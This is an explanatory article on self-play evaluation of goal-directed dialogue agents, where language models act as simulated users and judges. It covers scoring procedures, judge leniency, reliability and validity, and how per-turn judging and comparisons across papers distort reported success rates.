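# Using a stronger language model as both simulated user and judge in dialogue evaluation

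## How does self-play dialogue evaluation work?

Some dialogue agents, which are computer programs that converse with people, pursue a goal over many turns, such as getting a seller to lower a price or helping a frightened person calm down. The natural measure of such an agent is how often it reaches its goal. Self-play dialogue evaluation estimates this success rate by having large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT) play both sides of the conversation. A language model also decides whether the conversation reached its goal.

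Self-play dialogue evaluation has three roles: the agent under test, the simulated user and the judge. The simulated user is a language model instructed to play a human, such as a patient who fears losing a job, and to reply to whatever the agent writes. The judge, which papers also call a critic or a reward model, is a language model that reads the conversation and scores it or decides whether the goal has been reached. One model can fill several roles, in separate calls with separate instructions. Early studies used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, as both simulated user and judge. The argument for replacing it with a stronger model is that it was too lenient.

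### Why recorded replies are a poor yardstick

The older kind of test uses recorded human conversations. The tester cuts a conversation off before a reply, has the agent write that reply, and measures how closely it resembles the recorded one. The measure is often BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in words and short phrases. In their survey of the field, *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note that overlap scores often miss fluency, coherence and creativity.

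Conversation adds a worse problem, which *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls policy mismatch. The recorded user turns may not fit what the agent under test says. MultiWOZ is a collection of about 10,000 conversations in which people book hotels, restaurants and similar services. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants Indian food, the recorded assistant asks about the price range, and the user says expensive would be great. An agent under test might just as reasonably ask which part of town the user prefers, but the test would still feed it the recorded answer about price. For one agent, the paper reports an average BLEU score of 19.47, yet 4,686 of its 7,372 replies scored below 1. The same agent met the users' goals in 85.4% of conversations with recorded user turns and in 91.0% with a simulated user who responded to it. Part of that rise may come from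 the simulator being easier to serve than the recorded people, and the comparison does not separate this from the effect of removing the mismatch.

Capable models can score very badly on word overlap. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ESConv, a collection of emotional-support conversations. GPT-5 had a BLEU-4 score (the variant that counts phrases of up to four words) of 1.06, while a model with 8 billion parameters scored 3.01 after training on ESConv. GPT-5 evidently writes unlike ESConv's human supporters, but word overlap cannot show whether it supports people less well. A reply's effect may also appear only later in the conversation, as when a question at turn two does not help until turn six. *MIMESIS* (2026) states that success in multi-turn tasks in general does not reduce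 to a correct response at an isolated turn.

### The procedure, step by step

In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set out the version of the test that later papers still follow. They introduced PPDPP, a small language model that picks the agent's next strategy (reassure, ask a question, propose a counter-price) while a large model writes the sentence. They tested it on bargaining over second-hand goods (188 test cases), emotional support (130) and teaching a student to translate a sentence into Italian (113). In the main experiments, a single version of GPT-3.5 wrote the agent's sentences, played the user and judged the result.

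Each test starts from a case description, which in one emotional-support case gives an emotion (fear), a problem (a job crisis), and a situation (an email about cutting costs). The simulated patient receives the emotion and the problem and opens by describing the situation. The agent is told to act as a therapist and reduce the patient's distress. They take turns, and each reply must be one short sentence. Deng and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero for both speakers, so the same conversation history should always produce the same next message.

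After every exchange the judge receives the whole conversation and a multiple-choice question; for emotional support, it is whether the patient's issue has gone away. The researchers put the question ten times at a temperature of 1.1, high enough for the answers to vary, convert each answer to a number and take the mean:

$$v_t = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\mathcal{M}_r\left(a_t^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $a_t^{(i)}$ is the judge's $i$-th answer after turn $t$, $\mathcal{M}_r$ is the table that maps answers to numbers, and $l$ is 10. If $v_t$ reaches a threshold, the conversation ends as a success. If $v_t$ hasn't reached it after eight turns, the conversation counts as a failure.

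| Task | Possible answers and their values | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | no deal −1; deal 1 | 1.0 |
| Emotional support | feels worse −1; feels the same −0.5; feels better 0.5; issue solved 1 | 0.5 |
| Tutoring | wrong translation −1; no attempt −0.5; partly right 0.5; whole sentence right 1 | 1.0 |

The job-crisis case can illustrate the scoring, with invented answers from the judge. After the first exchange, six of the ten answers are "the same" and four are "better", which gives (6 × −0.5 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = −0.1, so the conversation continues. After the second, two are "the same" and eight are "better", which gives 0.3 and is still too low. After the third, seven are "better" and three are "solved", which gives (3.5 + 3) / 10 = 0.65. This is above 0.5, so the case is recorded as a success in three turns. PPDPP also needed three turns in the conversation that Deng and colleagues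 print for this case, compared with seven for GPT-3.5 with a plain instruction. In PPDPP's conversation, the patient ends by calling the therapist's words comforting and saying they are ready to work on the fear.

In bargaining and tutoring, the success threshold equals the highest possible value, 1.0, so all ten answers must agree that the goal is complete. In emotional support the threshold is 0.5, and nine answers of "better" and one of "solved" pass with an average of 0.55. Success there means roughly that the patient feels better, although the judge is asked about a solution. The paper's main text counts a value "not less than" the threshold as success, while the appendix requires a value above it, so ten answers of "better", which average exactly 0.5, pass under the first wording and fail under the second. Only the first wording can be right for bargaining and tutoring, since no value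 can exceed 1.0, but anyone who rebuilds the test has to choose between the two for emotional support.

Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) had already averaged sampled answers in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*. They had one model simulate how a persuasion dialogue might continue, sampled the simulated user's reaction to a donation request ten times, and mapped the reactions to values between −1 and 1. They used the average to choose the agent's next move. For the final evaluation, they recruited people to converse with the agent, partly out of concern that ChatGPT might favour dialogues it had written itself.

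### What the numbers mean

The success rate is the share of test conversations that the judge declares successful within the turn limit. In emotional support, the judge declared 110 of PPDPP's 130 conversations successful (84.62%), compared with 100 of 130 (76.92%) for GPT-3.5 with a plain instruction.

The average number of turns measures speed, but papers compute it differently. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) counts a failed conversation at the full limit of eight turns, while *EmoLLM* (2026) averages over successful conversations only. If five of ten conversations succeed at turn four and the rest fail at a limit of eight, the first rule gives 6 and the second gives 4. Under the second rule, an agent that fails every hard case can still look fast.

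Bargaining needs a further measure, because a buyer who pays the full asking price has also made a deal. Deng and colleagues use the sale-to-list ratio:

$$\text{SL} = \frac{\text{deal price} - \text{seller's target}}{\text{buyer's target} - \text{seller's target}}$$

For a mattress listed at $150 with a buyer's target of $135, a deal at $145 gives a ratio of −5 / −15 = 0.33, and a deal at $137.50 gives 0.83. If there is no deal, the ratio is 0. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) raised PPDPP's ratio from 0.228 to 0.338 but lowered its share of completed deals from 66.5% to 61.2%, since a buyer who pushes harder loses more sellers.

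The template is still in use. *METRO* (2026) keeps the eight-turn limit and averages the judge's answers, with a threshold of 0.6. Zhu and colleagues also average ten answers, but they allow ten turns and use GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge.

### How the first evaluators were validated

Before relying on GPT-3.5 as the judge, Deng and colleagues compared its choices with human labels on a sample of 50 self-play dialogues from each dataset. They report F1, which combines how often the judge is right when it picks a label with the share of human-labelled cases it finds; the maximum is 100. GPT-3.5 scored 93.4 on emotional support and 94.6 on tutoring. For bargaining, the paper gives 97.3 in one place and 93.7 in another. Two smaller open models, Vicuna and LLaMA-2, scored respectably on the other two tasks but only 73.6 and 71.1 on tutoring, which the researchers attribute to a lack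 of Italian in the models' training data.

To evaluate the simulated user, two annotators compared pairs of messages on naturalness and on usefulness, which the paper defines as consistency with the assigned role. In multi-turn conversations, they judged GPT-3.5 more natural than DialoGPT, an older dialogue model, in 78% of pairs and less natural in 2%. They judged GPT-3.5 more natural than the original human turns in 36% of pairs and less natural in 18%, with the rest ties. The usefulness results against the human turns were closer, with GPT-3.5 preferred in 33% of pairs and the human turns in 27%.

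These checks are reasonable, and they establish that GPT-3.5 could usually label a transcript as a human reader would and could write believable lines for a patient or a seller. But the labels come from people reading conversations between language models, not from people who had a problem and wanted help with it. F1 also doesn't show the direction of the errors. A judge that sometimes writes "solved" where readers chose "better" can get the same score as one that makes the opposite error, but only the first inflates success rates. A simulated patient's messages can also sound natural and fit the role even if the patient is far easier to comfort than a person would be. Nobody measured how human patients would have reacted to the same therapist.

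Human evaluation partly supported the ranking of systems. Three annotators compared responses from 100 dialogues and preferred PPDPP overall to each of three rival methods. For comforting, however, they preferred one rival, Ask-an-Expert, to PPDPP by 27% to 14%, although its success rate in emotional support was lower (80.0% against 84.6%).

He, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues*, later objected that ChatGPT's toneless style is unlike the varied ways people write. In their experiments, PPDPP succeeded in 51.5% of ESConv cases and ChatGPT with a plain instruction in 76.2%, reversing the original ranking. They were testing how well methods carried over from another collection of support conversations, so their result does not refute the original one, but it makes it hard to treat PPDPP's original 84.6% success rate as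 independent of the setup that produced it.

### Leniency, discrimination, reliability and validity

Saying that a judge is "good" runs together at least four properties. Suppose human readers count five of ten support conversations as successes.

A judge is lenient if it tends to score higher, or declare success more often, than the reference standard, which here is the human readers. If the readers pass five of the ten dialogues and the judge passes eight, the judge is lenient by 30 percentage points.

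Discrimination is how well the scores separate good conversations from bad ones, whatever their average level. If five of ten conversations deserve to pass, a judge that passes five at random is not lenient, but it has no discrimination. A judge that adds 0.3 to every correct score is lenient but still ranks all ten correctly. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded student essays. Their scores correlated with human scores about equally well, between 0.47 and 0.56 where 1 is perfect, but on the Portuguese essays the harshest and most generous models differed by 219 points out of 1,000.

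Reliability is how far scores repeat when someone reruns the evaluation or swaps in an interchangeable evaluator. A judge that passes the same eight conversations on Monday and Tuesday is reliable, even though it is wrong about at least three of them. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B repeated almost perfectly, although both models markedly favoured an answer because of its position in the pair. Yu and colleagues had earlier found an extreme case of this bias, in which ChatGPT chose the first of two identical replies 95% of the time.

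Validity is how far scores reflect what they are meant to measure. If the aim is to predict success with human users, a judge could agree with the readers on all ten transcripts and its scores could still lack validity, because people in distress might have given up on the agent at turn two. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats validity as one component of a broader "reliability", so "reliability" can mean different things in different papers.

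Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls made essay scores more stable but not more accurate. Deng and colleagues found that going from one sampled answer to ten raised the judge's F1 on emotional support from 88.2 to 93.4. These results are probably compatible. A single answer at a temperature of 1.1 contains a lot of random error, which averaging reduces. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all ten answers share, such as leniency.

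### When a check can replace the judge

Some goals can be checked without a judge's opinion. In MultiWOZ, each user has a written list of requirements, and a program can compare what the agent offered with that list and with the database of hotels and restaurants. A program could also check a translation exercise with a known answer, though Deng and colleagues used a model. In bargaining, a model has to extract the agreed price from the conversation, but the rest is arithmetic. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) defines success in bargaining as agreement at or below the buyer's target price, so a judge that reads the price correctly cannot count a higher one as a success. Emotional support has no comparable record to check, so the verdict depends wholly on how the judge interprets the transcript.

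A check of this sort removes the judge's leniency but still relies on the simulated user. When Cheng and colleagues trained an agent and its simulated user together, with task success as the reward, the success rate rose to nearly 98%, but their other measures suggested that reply quality may have suffered. The price rule has the same weakness. If the simulated seller gives in without a good reason, the low agreed price counts as a success, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do against a person who wanted the money.

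## Why give a stronger model both roles?

If a simulated seller gives in too easily, or a judge writes "solved" too soon, an obvious remedy is to put a more capable model in the job. The argument for doing this in both roles at once goes roughly as follows:

1. Weak simulated users yield more easily than people do.
2. Weak judges declare success more readily than human readers do.
3. More capable models yield less easily and declare success less readily.
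4. So a more capable model in both roles gives lower success rates.
5. So its success rates are more trustworthy.

The first three lines are empirical, and the third contains two separate claims, because a model could be a harsher judge without being a more stubborn patient. The fourth line follows well enough if nothing else changes. The fifth doesn't follow, because a lower score can be less accurate. Suppose human users would count 60% of an agent's conversations as successes, the old evaluator reports 80%, and the new one reports 30%. The old figure is off by 20 points and the new one by 30.

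Changing the scoring rule can also easily lower scores without a new model. In tests of LDPP, a planner that learns its strategies from recorded conversations, He and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as judge. They gave the answer "feels better" a value of 0.1 and required an average above 0.6, "to improve the robustness of evaluations". In the job-crisis example, seven answers of "better" and three of "solved" averaged 0.65 and passed PPDPP's threshold of 0.5. Under LDPP's rule, the same ten answers average 0.37 and fail. To pass, at least six of the ten must be "solved" if the rest are "better". This may well be a more sensible definition of success, but it doesn't make the judge's assessment of a conversation more accurate.

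The stronger model takes both roles because improving one does not make up for weakness in the other. If the simulated patient writes that the fear has gone, even an excellent judge has to count a success, because that is what the transcript contains. A lenient judge may still accept a tougher patient's guarded "thanks, I'll think about it" as a solution.

Some evidence suggests that simulated users yield too easily, at least in persuasion. In *METRO*, agents asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, and all eight methods succeeded less often with human participants than with simulated ones. The success rate of the agent with a plain instruction fell from 62.0% to 33.3%. In bargaining, however, five of the eight methods closed more deals with people. There were only five human participants, all from the researchers' group or their academic colleagues, so the exact sizes of these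 gaps are unreliable.

It is less clear whether more capable models hold out longer. When Deng and colleagues put different models in the buyer's role, Vicuna and LLaMA-2 got better prices than GPT-3.5 but closed fewer deals. They concluded that GPT-3.5, probably the most capable of the three, was more inclined to compromise. The models were playing the agent, not the simulated user, but the result still gives some reason to doubt that greater capability makes a model hold out longer.

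The instructions may matter as much as the model. Deng and colleagues did not tell the simulated patient how hard it should be to comfort. He, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Before Planning*, did specify this kind of detail when they tested a planner called UDP. They gave each simulated donor an income, a personality, a way of making decisions, and a setting that made the donor "hard" or "easy" to persuade. A stronger model may follow instructions like these more faithfully. In tutoring, however, the simulated student has to pretend not to know an Italian translation, and a model with better Italian has more knowledge to hide.

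For judges the argument looks better, at least where judging takes knowledge: Vicuna and LLaMA-2 were much worse than GPT-3.5 at checking the Italian.

### Which models researchers have used

Deng and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in every role. When they tried Vicuna and LLaMA-2 as the agent, they kept GPT-3.5 as user and judge, so that only the agent changed.

*Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced DPDP, which uses a small planner for familiar situations. When the planner's confidence is low, DPDP searches ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue. The paper kept PPDPP's instructions for the speakers and the judge, and took its baseline scores from the PPDPP paper. Later the same year, LDPP used a small open model as the agent, still with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

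Researchers used later models as simulated users before using them as judges. *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents* (2024) describes two simulated users built on GPT-4o, one that follows a list of goals and another that also draws on what people said in the original MultiWOZ conversations. UDP's developers switched the agent and the user to GPT-4o-mini but kept GPT-3.5 as the judge. They were concerned about realism and argue that giving all users the same instruction produces a neutral character close to the model's default personality.

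The move to newer models has been uneven. In 2026, *METRO* used GPT-4.1-mini to grade turns in the human transcripts that its method learns from, but still used GPT-3.5 to play the agent and judge the results. That same year, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge.

None of the papers on DPDP, LDPP, UDP, DialogXpert (a 2025 system discussed below) and METRO switched to a stronger model in both roles on the ground that GPT-3.5 was too lenient. None of them ran the same agents against both an old and a new pair of evaluators either, which is the experiment needed to support the argument.

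The closest evidence comes from the LDPP paper, which repeated its tests with a later version of GPT-3.5 as the judge. On ExTES, a larger collection of emotional-support conversations, the success rate of LDPP without its last training stage fell from 62.3% to 25.0%, and that of ChatGPT with a plain instruction fell from 81.0% to 67.5%. But the rate for ProCoT, a method in which the model reasons about the conversation before it picks a strategy, rose from 49.0% to 62.0%. A judge that was simply stricter would have lowered all three. Some of the change is probably noise, since the paper reports that success rates vary widely. The judge also decides when a conversation ends, so a new judge changes the conversations as well as the verdicts. Still, these large changes came from switching between two versions of the same model, neither of which is obviously stronger.

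### The same baseline at 75% and at 41%

Without a controlled experiment, one can look at methods that several papers tested on ESConv. A useful one is Proactive, in which the model picks a strategy from a list and then writes its reply. It succeeded in 75.4% of cases in Deng and colleagues' test and in 41.0% in UDP's. (The UDP paper also lists 0.304 for it, but this is the average of the judge's final scores and not a success rate.) A fall of 34 points looks like what one would expect when newer models replace lenient ones. But a great deal changed between the two tests:

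| | Deng and colleagues | He, Liao and colleagues (UDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and simulated user | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Judge | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Simulated patients | one standard instruction | eight personas |
| Turn limit | 8 | 10 |
| Value of "feels better" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Extra answer for the judge | none | "accepted", worth 1.0 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The judge is GPT-3.5 in both columns, so a stronger judge can't explain the fall. Of the other changes, two more turns and the extra answer "accepted" should make success easier, while the lower value for "feels better" and the higher threshold make it harder. The personas alone could explain much of the fall. In UDP's test, ProCoT succeeded with 72.7% of extraverted patients and 25.0% of introverted ones.

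LDPP's results make the stronger-evaluator reading harder still to maintain. These are the ESConv success rates of five methods in the three papers, in per cent:

| Method | Deng and colleagues | He and colleagues (LDPP) | He, Liao and colleagues (UDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 76.9 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| Proactive | 75.4 | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| ProCoT | 79.2 | 43.8 | 47.5 |
| ICL-AIF (a second model gives the agent advice) | 80.8 | 66.9 | 74.4 |
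| PPDPP | 84.6 | 51.5 | 70.9 |

In the middle column, Proactive falls almost exactly as far as it does in UDP's test, and the judge is the same June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 that Deng and colleagues used. The threshold was higher there too, but the agent, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, was also far weaker. He and colleagues noticed that with methods like Proactive, this small model often confused the two speakers' roles. An agent that starts talking like the patient will fail under almost any evaluator.

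The scores also fall by very different amounts. Between the first column and the last, ICL-AIF loses 6 points and Proactive loses 34, and ICL-AIF overtakes PPDPP. So subtracting a fixed amount for leniency won't correct old scores. Changing the test can also change which method looks best, and most readers of these papers care more about that than about the absolute scores.

### Scores from different tests in one table

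Later papers nevertheless tend to copy such numbers into a single table. *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner in which a language model proposes a few strategies at each turn and a small trained network chooses among them. Its main table lists DPDP at 99.2% on emotional support in an average of 2.13 turns, UDP at 83.2% in 7.59 turns, and the best version of DialogXpert at 98.8% in 2.31 turns.

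UDP trails DPDP by 16 points in the table, but most of that gap comes from differences between the tests, not the planners. PPDPP scored 84.6% in 4.56 turns in its own test and 70.9% in 7.65 turns in UDP's. Compared with PPDPP under roughly the same conditions, DPDP scored 14.6 points higher and UDP scored 12.3 points higher.

The persuasion results contain a starker case. Rakib and colleagues list success rates of 79.5% for LDPP and 46.3% for PPDPP in the same table, a gap of 33 points, but the first number comes from the LDPP paper and the second from the UDP paper. In the LDPP paper's own test, PPDPP reached 74.5%, so the gap was 5 points. There is also a labelling problem, because the main table names Vicuna 13B as PPDPP's model but the scores exactly match those that Deng and colleagues obtained with GPT-3.5.

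DPDP's near-perfect score is hard to interpret, even considered alone. Its success rate on emotional support rises from 90.0% with no searching ahead to 99.2% when it searches at every turn. It searches by trying out strategies on a simulated user and having a model score the outcome, so it plans using much the same kind of evaluator as the test does. Some of the gain presumably comes from better planning, but it is unknown how much of the gain would remain with a different simulated user or with a person.

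During self-play in DialogXpert, Rakib and colleagues used one model as agent, user and judge. The reported tests probably worked the same way, so each version of DialogXpert would have had a different evaluator. The success rate in emotional-support cases was 98.1% with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 96.5% with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, and 98.8% with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the most capable of the three. These results show that using a stronger model in every role doesn't guarantee a lower score. They don't refute the claim that stronger evaluators give lower scores, because the agent became stronger along with its evaluators.

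Rakib and colleagues report that their judge sometimes ended emotional support conversations too early and sometimes failed to end tutoring conversations after the student had reached the goal. The first error inflates the success rate and shortens the average conversation, so it may have contributed to those successes in 2.3 turns. The second error lowers the success rate and lengthens the average conversation. Because the same set-up was too lenient in one task and too strict in the other, leniency seems to depend on the task and the wording of the question as well as on the model. Rakib and colleagues call for better calibration of the judge, meaning adjusting it until its verdicts agree with a reference standard. This is a different remedy from using a more capable model, though one could do both.

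### Cost and convenience

Worry about leniency is a reason to use a strong model in each role, but two different strong models would work just as well. The reasons for using the same model in both are practical. Rakib and colleagues mention stable memory use and efficient training, since a laboratory that runs open models on its own machines has to load only one. With a commercial model, the same access arrangements cover both roles, and using one model makes the evaluation easier to report and easier for others to reproduce.

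Price can be a reason not to give a stronger model both roles. In Deng and colleagues' procedure, the judge answers ten times after each turn, so 130 emotional-support cases of up to eight turns require at most 1,040 replies from the simulated user and 10,400 answers from the judge. The judge doesn't cost ten times as much, because its answers are short and some providers return several for one prompt. But a tester with a small budget still has some reason to upgrade the simulated user and keep the same judge. UDP's developers ended up with that combination, though they don't give cost as the reason.

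Keeping the old evaluators also lets researchers reuse old scores. DPDP's developers could take their baselines from the PPDPP paper because they had kept its instructions. Anyone who replaces both the simulated user and the judge has to run every earlier method again, and some of these need many model calls. Rakib and colleagues estimate that DPDP's search takes about 30 calls for each choice of strategy, compared with 4 for DialogXpert.

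## How does a lenient judge inflate success rates?

A judge can mistakenly pass a conversation that failed (a false positive) or fail one that succeeded (a false negative). The measured success rate is too high whenever false positives outnumber false negatives. The size of the error depends on the agent as well as the judge, because an agent that fails often produces more failures for the judge to pass by mistake.

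### A judge described by two numbers

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple model of judge leniency. A judge applies the criteria correctly with probability $P_c$ and otherwise guesses. When it guesses, it marks the answer correct with probability $P_+$, called the leniency bias, whether or not the answer is correct.

A good answer passes if the judge applies the criteria, or if it guesses and the guess is favourable. A bad answer passes only through a favourable guess. The true-positive rate (the share of good answers that pass) and the false-positive rate (the share of bad answers that pass) are therefore:

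$$\text{TPR} = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+ \qquad\qquad \text{FPR} = (1-P_c)P_+$$

If an agent truly succeeds in a share $s$ of its conversations, the judge will report

$$s\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-s)\cdot\text{FPR} = (1-P_c)P_+ + P_c\,s$$

This is a straight line. The first term is the score of an agent that never succeeds at all. The second term multiplies every real difference between agents by $P_c$, which is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, so leniency comes with a loss of discrimination. (Anyone who knows both error rates can also solve the equation for $s$ and correct the score.)

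Thakur and colleagues estimated 0.66 and 0.99 for Llama2-70B, an open model from 2023, and 0.68 and 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained for judging. With those values the line gives:

| True success rate | Reported with $P_c$ = 0.66, $P_+$ = 0.99 | Reported with $P_c$ = 0.68, $P_+$ = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 6% |
| 40% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% | 40% |
| 90% | 93% | 67% |

A weak judge is not necessarily lenient. The two judges apply the criteria about equally often, and both shrink a ten-point gap to about seven, but the first adds 20 points to the score of an agent with a true success rate of 40%, while the second subtracts 7. The judged rate equals the true rate when $s = P_+$, so a judge inflates the scores of agents below that point and deflates the scores of agents above it.

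The estimates come from a much easier task than judging a therapy session. Nine language models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with known answers. Eleven language models and two string-matching rules then compared each answer with the reference answers, and the judge models replied with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Human judgments were the reference standard. Three annotators agreed with their majority vote 98.5% of the time, so the researchers used one annotator per answer after that.

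The line predicts the score Llama2-70B gave each of the nine models to within four points, but it doesn't fit JudgeLM. A judge with a $P_+$ of 0.19 should have scored all nine models below the human score, and JudgeLM scored eight of them above it. The published 0.19 is therefore probably an error, and the right-hand column is best read as a hypothetical judge. The good fit for Llama2-70B doesn't prove that judges guess, because two free parameters can reproduce any pair of error rates, whatever causes the errors, as long as good answers pass more often than bad ones.

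*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation with the error rates written in directly, and the rates it reports are far worse. In the study, 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If a dialogue judge accepted 96% of successful dialogues and rejected 25% of failed ones, true success rates of 40% and 50% would appear as 83% and 86%.

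In Jain and colleagues' data, the inflation was modest because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the judges had few chances to pass something bad. A very lenient judge can therefore look accurate when it is checked on mostly good material. The largest error by any single judge was an underestimate, which put one model at 75.2% when the human figure was 92.8%.

Weak agents have a related problem, which is that more of their successes are false. *Mining or Synthesis?* gives the formula for programs that check mathematical reasoning. If all true successes pass, and failures pass at rate $\epsilon$, then the false share of all passes, in the notation of *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), is

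$$\Psi(\alpha) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate. With $\epsilon$ at 0.34, as for Llama2-70B, 8% of the declared successes are false for an agent at 80%, and 34% are false for an agent at 40%.

### Judging after every turn

Each quiz answer got one verdict. In Deng and colleagues' procedure the judge gives a verdict after every exchange, up to eight times, and the first pass ends the conversation. Take a conversation that is going nowhere, and let $f$ be the chance that the judge wrongly passes it after any one turn. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false pass somewhere along the way is

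$$1-(1-f)^8$$

With $f = 0.10$, the judge would count 57% of failed conversations as successes, and with $f = 0.02$ it would count 15%. If the judge never missed a real success, an agent that helps half its patients would score 78% at $f = 0.10$, and one that helps 40% would score 74%.

Under the stopping rule, a judge that misses a real improvement at turn four can still catch it at turn five, but a false pass at turn four is final. For example, a judge that is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, asked once at the end about an agent that truly succeeds half the time, reports 50% on average and so is not lenient. Asked after every turn, the same judge reports 76% to 78%, depending on when the real successes happen. A tester who validates a judge on finished transcripts and finds no leniency can therefore still get badly inflated scores when using it turn by turn.

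Some false passes don't change the success rate. If a patient would have felt better at turn six anyway, a false pass at turn two changes only the average number of turns. With $f$ at 0.10, the judge would stop 41% of such conversations too soon, which makes the agent look faster than it is.

Independence is an extreme assumption, though, because the judge rereads the whole conversation each time, and most of the transcript at turn five was already there at turn four. At the opposite extreme, a conversation either misleads the judge at every turn or never does, so eight verdicts are no worse than one and the share of failures that pass stays at 10%. Real judges presumably fall in between. If half of all failing conversations never mislead the judge and the other half have a 20% chance of misleading it at each turn, the average $f$ is still 0.10, but 42% of the failures pass within eight turns.

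A success the judge declares late in a conversation also deserves more suspicion than one it declares early. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same problem in programming, where a model keeps trying until its code passes imperfect tests. The false-positive rate rises with the number of attempts because the easy tasks pass within a few tries, leaving the hard ones, where false passes are more likely. Similarly, the conversations still running at turn seven are mostly the difficult ones.

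### Asking the judge ten times

Averaging ten answers per turn lowers $f$ when the errors are random, but whether it helps in a given conversation depends on what the judge usually answers there. Suppose the tester takes a majority vote of nine independent yes-or-no answers about a failed conversation. If each answer has a 30% chance of being wrongly favourable, the vote cuts the chance of a false pass to about 10%. If each has a 70% chance, the vote raises it to about 90%. Taking more samples makes the verdict more likely to match the judge's usual answer, even when that answer is wrong.

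A stricter threshold can compensate for a judge's leniency, but it also misses more real successes. In bargaining and tutoring, all ten answers must agree, so a wrong answer that the judge gives 70% of the time is accepted only 3% of the time. If the judge recognises a real success 90% of the time, though, all ten answers will confirm it in only 35% of such cases.

Language-model judges often seem to be wrong about the same item. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, got past at least six of eight judges. It also found that when there are many candidate answers to choose from, voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions, so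 voting is not always harmful.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that repeated calls to the same Qwen3 judge had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on LLMBar, a test designed to mislead judges. A correlation of 1 would mean that every repeat makes the same errors. Adding votes raised the smallest judge's accuracy only slightly, from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

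Pooling the verdicts of different models only partly corrects for leniency. A majority vote of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and all 14 judges missed the same 26% of it. Rejecting an item when at least four judges voted against it raised the rejection rate to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback.

### Why judges are lenient

The simplest explanation is that judges miss errors, and a judge that finds no fault in an answer will pass it. This fits the quiz results, where worse judges accepted about as many correct answers as better ones but rejected far fewer wrong ones. It also matters how visible the fault is. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of those that were incomplete, such as a list of Tudor monarchs without their numbers. The human guidelines explicitly count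 such answers as wrong. Emotional support may be especially prone to this error, because a patient who is calmer but still has the problem is a similar partial success. None of these studies tested that.

Training that rewards agreeableness is a popular explanation for lenient judging, but less evidence supports it. Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, and people tend to like agreeable answers, so a model might carry the habit into its verdicts as a judge. Jain and colleagues call their finding "agreeableness bias", but they define it by the two error rates, which would look the same if the judges had overlooked the mistakes. Comparing one model before and after that training would be a better test. Some evidence also counts against a general habit of approval. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work by Kundu and Barbosa (2024) in which language models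 graded essays lower than people did, and a later study in which models penalised minor errors that people let go.

Judges also respond to surface cues. Thakur and colleagues submitted "Yes" and "Sure" as the answer to every quiz question, and some judges, notably Llama2-70B, marked a significant number of these as correct. The researchers suspect that an irrelevant answer confuses the judge into evaluating one of the reference answers instead. Adding harmless padding to answers in LLMBar produced a verbosity bias of 0.547 in the smallest Qwen3 judge and still about 0.13 in the newer MiniMax models. In a dialogue, the obvious cue is politeness. A careless judge may count a therapy session as a success because the simulated patient thanks the therapist and calls the advice comforting, even if nothing has improved.

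Vague criteria make all of this possible, but they can push scores either way. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that was too harsh. It was meant to count false assertions by agents working in a team, but it counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error when the researchers scored them in the same way. In emotional support, by contrast, the mismatch between question and threshold makes success easier. Spelling out the criteria is sensible, but in the quiz study only the best judges seemed to benefit from longer guidelines, while the others agreed with people less.

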